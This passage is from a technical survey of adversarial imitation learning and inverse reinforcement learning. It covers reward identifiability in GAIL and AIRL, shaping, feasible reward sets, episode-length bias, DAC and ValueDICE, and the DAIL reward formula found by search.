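The experiments covered eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations and three random seeds each. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier adversarial methods on all eight, and reached near-expert returns with much less interaction on four of them, including Hopper Hop and Finger Spin. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining, and made training unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster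 and steadier, most clearly on Walker Stand and Walker Walk.

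## What reward function is recovered

At GAIL's ideal solution without an entropy bonus, the discriminator outputs ½ on every state-action pair that the expert visits, so the final reward is the same on all of them. If episodes have equal length, all policies that stay on these pairs therefore earn the same total reward. On pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the objective does not determine the discriminator's output. For these reasons, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

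Before training reaches this point, the reward varies between pairs, but it depends on the current policy. In the one-state problem, suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and the learner takes it with probability 0.95. The ideal discriminator then gives a reward of 0.67 for action 1 and 1.10 for action 2. This reward moves the learner back toward the expert's probabilities, but a new agent trained on it without an entropy bonus would always take action 2. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) gives dependence on the policy and on the dynamics as reasons why adversarial rewards fail on later tasks.

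The dual costs in Ho and Ermon's equivalence theorem are different, because the learned policy is soft-optimal for them when the entropy bonus has weight λ > 0. At λ = 1, GAIL's learner picks action 1 with probability 0.65, and the rewards for the two actions are 0.870 and 0.251. The difference of 0.619 equals log(0.65/0.35), so this reward explains the learner's biased policy rather than the expert's. The expert's policy would need a difference of 2.197.

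As λ shrinks, the learner's policy approaches the expert's and the difference in reward approaches zero. Dividing this difference by λ gives the log-odds of the learner's policy, which approach the expert's log-odds of 2.197. In principle, the reward still reflects the expert's preferences, but the difference becomes so small that sampling error can easily hide it.

### Every state potential gives another reward

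Even exact knowledge of the expert's policy leaves many rewards possible. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for a reward r with entropy weight λ. Rearranging the identity λ log π_E = Q − V from the comparison with cloning, now with discounting and with s′ as the next state, gives

r(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) also proves the converse. If r is defined by this formula, with any function V of the state, then the expert's policy is soft-optimal for r. Adding γE[V(s′)] to r gives each action the value Q = λ log π_E + V. The soft-optimal value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), summed over actions, which equals V because the expert's probabilities sum to 1. So V satisfies the equation for soft-optimal values. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the soft-optimal value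 function.

The policy therefore contains no information about V. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries but the policy has only 300 independent numbers, so 100 remain free, one per state.

Any two rewards that fit differ by a shaping term, W(s) − γE[W(s′)], for some function W. The discounted sum of these terms over a trajectory cancels in expectation except for W at the starting state, which is the same for all policies. Shaping therefore doesn't change the difference in expected return between any two policies in the training environment.

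Setting V = 0 gives the simplest reward that fits the expert's policy, λ log π_E. This reward represents the expert's long-term planning as an immediate preference. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly choose it by assuming that action probabilities are proportional to exp(r), which treats the demonstrator as short-sighted.

In the one-state problem, choice odds of 9 to 1 determine only the difference in reward, which is λ log 9, or 2.197λ. If λ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because an expert with strong preferences and a lot of randomness can behave exactly like one with weak preferences and little randomness. A wrong guess for λ does no harm if a later learner uses the same guess, since multiplying the reward and λ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. But if the true λ is 1 and the analyst assumes 0.1, the recovered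 difference is 0.22, and a learner that optimises it with an entropy weight of 1 picks action 1 with probability only 0.55.

Without entropy regularization, the reward is far more ambiguous. If the expert always takes one particular action in each state, its behavior is consistent with any positive reward for that action and zero reward for the others.

### Why shaping matters in a new environment

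A shaping term depends on where actions lead, so it can mislead a learner when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. With γ = 1, shaping can move the reward one step earlier, so that the reward is +1 for action a, −1 for action b and 0 in A and B. Under either reward, the best policy alternates between S and A.

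If the two actions swap destinations, the agent switches to action b under the true reward and still reaches A. Under the shaped reward, it keeps taking action a, which now always leads to B.

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered. They prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

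### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues built on this analysis, includes the learner's action probabilities in the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

Here D is high for the expert. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). Over an episode, the learner therefore maximises the total of f plus its causal entropy, with λ = 1. At the ideal solution D is still ½, which now means that exp f equals π_E(a | s), so f varies even though D is constant. In the one-state problem, f is −0.105 for action 1 and −2.303 for action 2, which gives the correct difference of 2.197.

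With no restriction on f, this recovers log π_E, the reward with V = 0. It is a valid reward in the training environment but may mislead a learner elsewhere. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the transitions are deterministic and that training reaches the optimal f. It also requires a "decomposability" condition, which holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft-optimal value function plus a constant.

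The proof compares the two expressions for log π_E:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Moving all terms in s to one side leaves γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. The terms in s don't depend on s′, so V − h has the same value at every successor of s. Linked states therefore share one value of V − h, and if all states are linked, V − h is a constant c. Substituting back gives g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c.

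The three-state example fails the condition because S is not linked to A or B. Adding 2 to the reward in S and subtracting 2/γ in A and B changes no decision, since every visit to S leads directly to A or B. For γ close to 1, the rewards become about 2 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B. In a new environment where the agent can stay in S, it would stay there forever under this reward but still go to A under the true reward. Allowing the agent to stay in S during training links the states and removes the ambiguity.

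This result relies on g depending only on the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if g may also depend on the action, the whole family of shaped rewards fits again, even with h included.

### What the transfer experiments found

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal under new transition probabilities. AIRL recovered a shaped reward when g also depended on the action, and the policy trained on it in the new environment was only slightly better than random.

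When the wall in a continuous maze was moved between training and testing, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led the agent to the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and then its two front legs were disabled. The table shows average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial design whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories.

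| What carries over to the disabled robot | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Using AIRL's reward, the disabled robot learned to crawl forward on its hind legs, but its policy scored only 41% as high as one trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL also mixes the effect of the method with the effect of retraining, because the AIRL agent was retrained on the disabled robot, unlike the GAIL policy.

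A reward that depends only on the state can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811. The drop may be partly because the usual reward for this task penalizes large actions, and a state-only reward cannot represent that penalty exactly.

### Criticism of AIRL's conditions

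The linking condition can hold even when the agent's actions have no influence. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. All states are linked, but the soft-optimal policy is uniform even if one state gives a reward 10 higher than the rest, so no number of demonstrations would reveal that state.

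Cao and colleagues replace the condition with an exact one. For a state-only reward, r(s) cancels in the comparison of two actions a and b:

λ log(π_E(a | s) / π_E(b | s)) = γ(E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b]).

The policy therefore reveals only how actions differ in the expected value of the next state. Suppose some state-only reward explains the policy. The data then determine that reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. In deterministic environments, this requirement is equivalent to the linking condition. In random environments, the two are equivalent if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

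*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds decomposable environments that do not yield a disentangled reward. It proposes the condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1 instead, where P is the transition matrix. This condition cannot be sufficient if P describes the transitions under one fixed policy. In the three-state example, P − I has the required rank of 2 under a policy that uses both actions, but the shift of reward between S and the other states still cannot be detected.

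Random transitions also cause a problem for AIRL's discriminator. The function f contains h(s′), which depends on the next state sampled, whereas log π_E(a | s) does not. If g depends only on the state and every next state is possible after every action, f can match log π_E for every transition only if the expert's policy is uniform. So AIRL with a state-only g generally cannot reach its ideal solution in such an environment, even with unlimited data. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the expert's advantage, but this doesn't by itself guarantee that g is correct.

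The deterministic theorem is also limited because it assumes that AIRL has reached the global optimum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching it.

### Using several environments or discount factors

A second expert with the same reward function but a different discount factor can help separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose an expert chooses between a reward x now and a reward y one step later, all other rewards are known to be 0, and λ = 1. Its log-odds of taking x are x − γy. With x = 1, y = 2 and γ = 0.9, it takes x with probability 0.31. The rewards x = 0.1 and y = 1 give the same probability, so this expert's choices cannot distinguish the two pairs of rewards. An expert with γ = 0.5 takes x with probability 0.50 under the first pair and 0.40 under the second, so its choices can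 distinguish them.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version, which covers two experts whose environments differ in discount factor, dynamics or both. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. If the two environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. The result holds even when the reward depends on actions as well as states.

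*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix rank condition for when two environments with the same discount factor have dynamics different enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has a set of shaping terms V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Both sets always contain the constants, and the rank condition requires that they have no other terms in common.

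### Using a fixed horizon

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the reward function is the same at every step and the episode has a fixed end, because the expert's policy then changes as the end approaches. Kim and colleagues (2021) study this case for deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return), so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities determines the difference in their returns. They call identifying these differences weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that the data also determine the reward of each state-action pair, up to one constant.

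Recovering rewards from returns requires enough variety in the trajectories. Cao and colleagues give an example where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Paths that start in A and visit seven states can have visit counts for A, B and C of (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) or (4, 3, 0). If the reward depends only on the state and γ = 1, each path's return gives one linear equation in the three rewards. The equations for these three counts are independent, so they determine the rewards up to a constant.

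In the earlier example, where the agent alternates between S and either A or B, every seven-state path starting at S visits S four times, so the equations cannot separate the reward of S from a shift in the rewards of A and B. More generally, Kim and colleagues (2021) ask whether the agent can reach every state-action pair after exactly the same number of steps. The agent cannot do this in periodic environments like this one.

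Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and a known final reward. For deterministic transitions, they show that if the agent can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 is enough.

### Transfer when the expert's policy is only estimated

All of these theorems assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward can fit two experts almost perfectly, satisfy the rank condition and still fail completely in a new environment.

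The example has states 0 and 1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The expert in the first environment acts uniformly at random, and the expert in the second does so almost uniformly. If the sign of the reward is reversed, the first expert is still exactly optimal and the second is suboptimal only by an amount of order β. The rank condition holds for every positive β, so this suboptimality can be arbitrarily small while the condition still holds.

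In a third environment, the agent chooses whether to stay in state 1 or leave it, and always returns from state 0. Under the soft-optimal policies with λ = 1, the agent should leave state 1 with probability 0.34, but with the reversed reward it leaves with probability 0.64.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its soft-optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward in each. They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the principal angles between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. A small angle means that a shaping term in one environment is almost a shaping term in the other, so the estimated reward can be far off even when the error in the estimated policies is small. They prove that a reward transfers to any dynamics if it fits at least two experts in sufficiently different environments well enough, but for a single expert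 they prove transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

They also give an algorithm that takes at most on the order of m²/ε̂² steps to find a reward under which all m experts are ε̂-optimal. The algorithm assumes that another procedure solves the reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. How small ε̂ has to be depends on the angles.

These limits are consistent with the 1/N rate for linear reward weights in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because that result does not count errors that leave behaviour unchanged.

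### Feasible reward sets

Another approach is to estimate all the rewards that explain the expert and postpone the choice among them. For an expert that is optimal without an entropy bonus, a reward r belongs to this feasible set if some function v of the state satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′) | s, a] for every s and a,

and the expert's return equals the average of v over starting states. The inequalities make v an upper limit on what any policy can earn, and the equality means that the expert reaches it. All the conditions are linear in r and v.

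Whether a reward is feasible depends on where every action leads, including actions the expert never takes. The sample complexity of these methods therefore concerns the dynamics as well as the demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the other set. They prove that an error of ε with failure probability δ requires at least on the order of

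H³|S||A|(log(1/δ) + |S|)/ε²

samples. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), their algorithm US-IRL matches this bound when the learner can query a simulator for the next state after any state-action pair. For many states, the bound has the same form as MB-TAIL's interaction requirement, H³|S|²|A|/ε², although MB-TAIL counts whole episodes. Both learners need transition estimates that are accurate enough for many rewards at once.

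A learner with only recorded data may never see some actions. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites an offline upper bound of order H⁴|S|²C*/ε² for a closely related target, where C* measures how poorly the data cover the relevant state-action pairs. According to *Reward Compatibility*, other offline work estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set and proves that they are the tightest a learner can recover from such data.

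### Demonstrators who are not optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends feasible sets to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known upper limit ε_k on its suboptimality. The equality in the definition becomes an inequality, and the learner keeps only rewards under which every demonstrator k falls short of the best return by at most ε_k. The theory scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and it defines returns as per-step averages.

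Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the true rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A demonstrator takes the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so its average reward is 0.54 and its shortfall from the optimal 0.6 is 0.06. With ε₁ = 0.06, the constraint rules out every reward under which another action earns over 0.075 more than the first. A single imperfect demonstrator is therefore enough to show that always taking the first action is within 0.075 of optimal.

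Kim and colleagues (2026) prove two general bounds on this worst-case loss. One is the distance from the optimal occupancy measure to a mixture of the demonstrators' measures, plus the mixture's average ε. In the example, this bound is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, much looser than 0.075. The other requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one of their constraints, but no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal.

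Adding a new demonstrator never enlarges the set. It strictly shrinks the set if the new demonstrator's ε is below α/M, where M is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside those pairs. For example, if M = 100 and α = 0.2, any ε below 0.002 is small enough.

Kim and colleagues (2026) also construct cases in which their first bound is arbitrarily small, but maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods still choose a reward whose optimal policy loses a fixed amount. Their guarantee depends on correct values of ε_k, since a limit set too low can exclude the true reward. The constraints also cannot rule out a constant reward, however many demonstrators there are, because it makes every demonstrator optimal. Their practical method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

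## How practical algorithms depart from the analysed ones

Most of the theorems assume complete demonstrations, episodes of equal length, fresh samples from the current policy, and a learner that never sees the true reward. Common implementations and benchmarks break all of these assumptions, and the effect on the scores ranges from harmless to large.

### Thinned demonstrations in the original experiments

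In their 2016 experiments, Ho and Ermon trained each expert on the task's true cost function and gave the learners between 1 and 240 expert trajectories, depending on the task. The table shows average scores without an entropy bonus for the smallest and largest datasets on six of the nine tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −494 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,840 | 4,463 |
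| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 51 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 32 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 1,612 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 1,397 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | −11.0 / −4.8 | −67.2 / −8.3 | −4.1 |

The averages for the first five tasks cover 50 episodes from a single training run, while those for the smaller tasks cover several runs. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25, so luck in training probably affects some entries. GAIL also used far more interaction data than demonstration data, with 25 million state-action pairs from interaction on most of the locomotion tasks and 75 million on the humanoid.

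The demonstrations were subsampled from full episodes. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure, which keeps every 20th step from a random starting point to make imitation harder. A 1,000-step episode then supplies 50 state-action pairs, so 25 demonstrations contain 1,250 labelled actions, little more than one full episode.

Thinning hurts cloning more than occupancy matching. The random starting point makes every step equally likely to be kept, so the kept pairs still give an unbiased estimate of the expert's average reward. Neighbouring states are also similar, so the missing pairs would add little information about which regions the expert visits. In the earlier mixing example, 1,000 dependent steps counted as only about ten independent ones. But cloning loses 95% of its training examples. Kostrikov and colleagues report that cloning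 is competitive with GAIL when the trajectories are complete.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking ValueDice* that one complete trajectory was enough for behavioural cloning to come close to the expert's performance on standard locomotion tasks. Their clone used weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that limits overfitting. They point out that these simulators have deterministic transitions and few starting states, so an accurate clone retraces the expert's path and its errors have little chance to compound.

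Thinning and weak regularization therefore explain much of cloning's poor performance on the simpler robots, but they may not explain all of it on harder ones. In the humanoid experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), cloning scored far below GAIL even with 64 demonstrations.

### Rewards that depend on episode length

The divergence-based derivations ignore additive constants in the reward, which is safe only if all episodes have the same length. Many tasks end early when a robot falls or reaches its goal. GAIL's reward, −log D, is always positive, so a longer episode can earn more whatever the expert did. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the totals are:

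- reaching the goal in 2 steps: 2 × 0.69 = 1.39
- wandering for 100 steps: 100 × 0.69 = 69.3

Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) show that even an ideal discriminator may not correct this. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2 and back before taking the expert's route.

The outward step makes up half of both the expert's and the learner's moves, so its density ratio u is 1 and its reward is log 2, or 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so u is 2 and the reward is log 3, or 1.10. The return step has a reward of 0 because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the learner's route, which includes the loop, earns 2.44.

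More loops do not lower the reward for looping, because the outward step remains half of the learner's moves. The reward for finishing rises to log(n + 2) when the learner loops n times per episode. But finishing at once becomes better only when that reward exceeds 34.5, which would take about 10¹⁵ loops per episode.

A reward that is always negative, such as log(1 − D), has the opposite bias, because the agent can limit its losses by ending the episode quickly, for example by falling over. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so it also encourages the agent to end episodes early.

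The repair is to treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state that lasts forever. Implementations usually give this state a reward of zero without stating it. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add a feature that marks the absorbing state, and train the discriminator on it for both the expert and the learner. The return from the last real step T is then

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

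In the example, the expert reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner, so it spends more discounted time there. An ideal discriminator trained on discounted visits gives that state a reward of 0.703 per step. The expert's route now earns 70.03 and the loop 69.05, so the learner no longer gains by looping. The fix restores the infinite-horizon setting of the original theory. In practice, the researchers found that training the value network on transitions into the absorbing state was more stable than using the formula directly.

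In their experiments, the bias was strong enough that a policy trained on Hopper with an untrained discriminator, which output 0.5 for every pair, scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations. This was a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block, the positive reward without the repair failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the repaired method learned quickly.

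GAIL's high score on Hopper is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. HalfCheetah is a better test because its episodes do not end when the agent falls, and GAIL matched the expert there too.

### An ablation with half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tested more than 50 design choices together. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five in simulated locomotion and five with a robotic hand. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th step.

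The study began with a random search over 57 settings and more than 120,000 agents. After removing clearly poor options, the researchers trained over 250,000 more agents while still varying 43 settings. They measured each agent's return ten times during training and averaged the results, so fast learning counted as well as final performance. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of this average across all other settings, which is roughly what a user could expect from trying 13 random configurations.

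The table gives the main results for the reward, written in terms of the density ratio u.

| Reward | Sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, log(1+u) | Positive | Best on tasks that reward survival if there is no absorbing state; best with human demonstrations |
| AIRL, log u | Either | Best with artificial demonstrations and an absorbing state |
| Negative variant, log(u/(1+u)) | Negative | Often worst on tasks that reward survival; close to AIRL with an absorbing state and artificial demonstrations |
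| FAIRL, −u log u | Either | Much worse than the others |

GAIL's large advantage on survival tasks disappeared once the absorbing state was present, as the bias calculation predicts. Rescaling the observations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 could greatly help or harm performance, depending on the task, and often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm.

Theory gives a reason to restrict the discriminator, because an unrestricted one can separate any finite sample of expert behaviour from the learner's behaviour. Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of regularizing it. Spectral normalization, which limits how steeply the network's output can change, worked best overall. Gradient penalties, which target steep slopes directly, did about as well as dropout and weight decay, two standard supervised-learning tools. On the four easiest locomotion tasks,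 the discriminator needed no explicit regularizer.

The best weight-decay coefficient was 10, much larger than in supervised learning, and the best dropout setting removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden activations. Without a regularizer inside the network, the best discriminator learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A low learning rate can therefore limit the discriminator even when its architecture could represent a much larger class of functions. The generalization bounds do not capture this effect because they depend on the whole class, not just the functions that training reaches.

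The ranking of regularizers also depends on the task. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues tested five options on three small arcade games. On average, GAIL scored highest without a regularizer and lowest with spectral normalization.

Practice also departs from the analysis in how researchers choose settings. Orsini and colleagues ranked configurations by the true reward, which an imitator in a real application does not have. Their scores show what well-tuned methods can achieve, but not whether a user could find the same settings from demonstrations alone. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in a common setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial ones.

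### Human demonstrators

Most benchmark experts are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They fit the theory well because their actions depend only on the current state and the learner can usually represent a similar policy. A human demonstrator, however, may pause to think and then act without any visible change in the state. The same state can then lead to either pausing or acting, and the choice can depend on the past.

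Orsini and colleagues compared human and artificial demonstrations on two tasks with the robotic hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The human demonstrators could end an episode when they considered the task complete, and some of their episodes ran longer than the agent's, which always lasted 200 steps. There may therefore be no policy that matches the human occupancy measure exactly, in which case the realizability assumption fails.

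Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularization worked better with human demonstrations. Having the discriminator ignore the actions also helped, possibly because the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed. GAIL's reward outperformed AIRL's on these demonstrations, but AIRL's was better with artificial ones.

The proposed explanation is that a bounded divergence helps when exact matching is impossible. The Jensen-Shannon divergence assigns a finite penalty to visiting a state the expert never visits, whereas AIRL's reverse KL divergence becomes infinite. The explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but two tasks with unusual episode lengths are too few to confirm it.

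### Training on old data

Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) trains its discriminator on a replay buffer of all past transitions, which reduced the required environment interaction by a factor of ten on average. Importance weights could correct for the difference between the buffer and the current policy. Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) omitted them because the weights are hard to estimate and can have high variance, and the algorithm worked well without them.

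The omission changes the objective. In the one-state problem, suppose the expert and the current policy both take action 1 with probability 0.9, but the average over the buffer is 0.7. An ideal discriminator trained on the buffer gives AIRL rewards of 0.25 for action 1 and −1.10 for action 2. The next update therefore moves the policy away from the expert, even though the two already match.

The convergence proof for off-policy training covers only recent data, but Orsini and colleagues found that keeping all data worked better in most environments.

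ValueDICE, introduced by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removes the need for current samples without changing the target. It starts from an exact formula for the reverse KL divergence:

−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = min over x of log E_{ρ_E}[e^x] − E_{ρ_π}[x].

Up to a constant, the best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E). The second average still requires samples from the policy, so the method writes x as a difference of values,

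x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. Along a trajectory, each −γν term cancels the next ν term after discounting, and only the first value remains. The learner therefore solves

max over π, min over ν of log E_{ρ_E}[exp(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1−γ)E[ν(s₀, a₀)].

The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over starting states. The function ν estimates the long-run cost of an action, so the algorithm needs neither an explicit reward nor a separate reinforcement learning method.

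The implementation also departs from this formula by estimating the logarithm of an average from small batches, which introduces bias. If e^x is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the correct value is log 5, or 1.61, but batches of one example give 1.10 on average. The implementation also uses a single sampled next state inside the exponential, which adds bias when transitions are random. Kostrikov and colleagues (2019) found that corrections for the batch bias made almost no difference on their benchmarks.

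When interaction is available, ValueDICE adds replay data to both sides of the comparison. If ρ_B is the distribution in the buffer and α < 1 is its weight, the policy minimises

KL((1−α)ρ_π + αρ_B ‖ (1−α)ρ_E + αρ_B).

This is still zero when the policy matches the expert, so old data do not move the solution as they can in DAC.

### Does ValueDICE beat cloning offline?

ValueDICE can also run without any interaction, and the original paper reported that it outperformed cloning offline. This was surprising because cloning's worst-case rate is optimal for offline methods up to logarithmic factors, though another method can still do better on particular tasks. Li and colleagues (2022) investigated the improvement and found that it did not come from distribution matching.

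They first consider γ = 0. With T recorded pairs, and averages in place of sums, the objective becomes

log[(1/T) Σ exp ν(s_t, a_t)] − (1/T) Σ E_{a∼π}[ν(s_t, a)].

Suppose the policy sometimes takes an action that the expert did not take in a recorded state. The value of that action appears only in the second term, so the adversary can raise it without limit and drive the objective to minus infinity. The best policy must therefore copy the recorded actions, as a clone does. The objective does not constrain the policy in states outside the data. Even this version, which ignores all later steps, could outperform the cloning baseline in experiments, so planning ahead could not explain the advantage.

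For γ > 0, they prove the equivalence only for a tabular method, not for ValueDICE itself. This method minimises the sum of absolute differences in occupancy, with a finite horizon, one demonstration and optimisation only over recorded states. Under these conditions, cloning is the unique solution. They conjecture that the same holds for other adversarial methods, because none of them has guidance in unrecorded states without interaction or known dynamics.

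ValueDICE outscored behavioural cloning largely because of regularization. Its implementation penalised the network weights, and cloning nearly matched the expert too once it used weight decay. The form of the policy also mattered. The cloning baseline in the ValueDICE paper learned a stochastic policy, while Li and colleagues trained a deterministic one and found that learning the randomness with shared network layers reduced performance.

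ValueDICE did better than GAIL and DAC with complete demonstration trajectories but worse with subsampled ones. A likely reason is that the next state in a complete trajectory is also the current state of the following transition, so training constrains the learned function ν there. Subsampling usually removes that following transition, so ν can take almost any value at the next state.

Later evidence does not show a clear advantage for non-adversarial distribution matching either. According to Chirra and colleagues, results for ValueDICE and IQ-Learn were mixed in studies from 2024, and adversarial methods often performed as well or better.

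### Reward formulas found by search

Chirra and colleagues (2025) searched for a reward formula that trained well instead of deriving one from a divergence. They started with the rewards of GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and the negative variant, written as code. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new combinations. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the expert, as measured by Wasserstein distance. This selection did not use the true reward.

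The search tested 200 candidates in three hours on a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

r = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1), with x = log u.

This simplifies to u³/((1+u)(1+u²)), where u is the density ratio. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.25 when the learner matches the expert. At x = −2, which the researchers associate with nearly random behaviour, it is only 0.002. GAIL's reward there is 0.127, or 18% of its value at a match, so GAIL still noticeably rewards poor behaviour.

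On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting formulas. It also did significantly better than all four on two other arcade games. On five locomotion tasks, its mean score was higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. These tests used ten thinned demonstrations and 16 random seeds.

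The advantage over GAIL depended on the discriminator's regularizer. The table gives average scores on the three games, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator's output | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

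The search used one fixed set of discriminator settings, so the formula may be partly adapted to them. But a second search on the same game produced similar curves, and DAIL's formula ranked among the top five in a search on a different game.

Chirra and colleagues write that DAIL's reward does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and therefore lacks theoretical guarantees. The rule used earlier in this account of discriminators, in which an f-divergence gives the reward u f′(u) − f(u), leads to a different conclusion. For any smooth reward r(u) that increases with u, define

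f(u) = u ∫ r(t)/t² dt, with the integral running from 1 to u.

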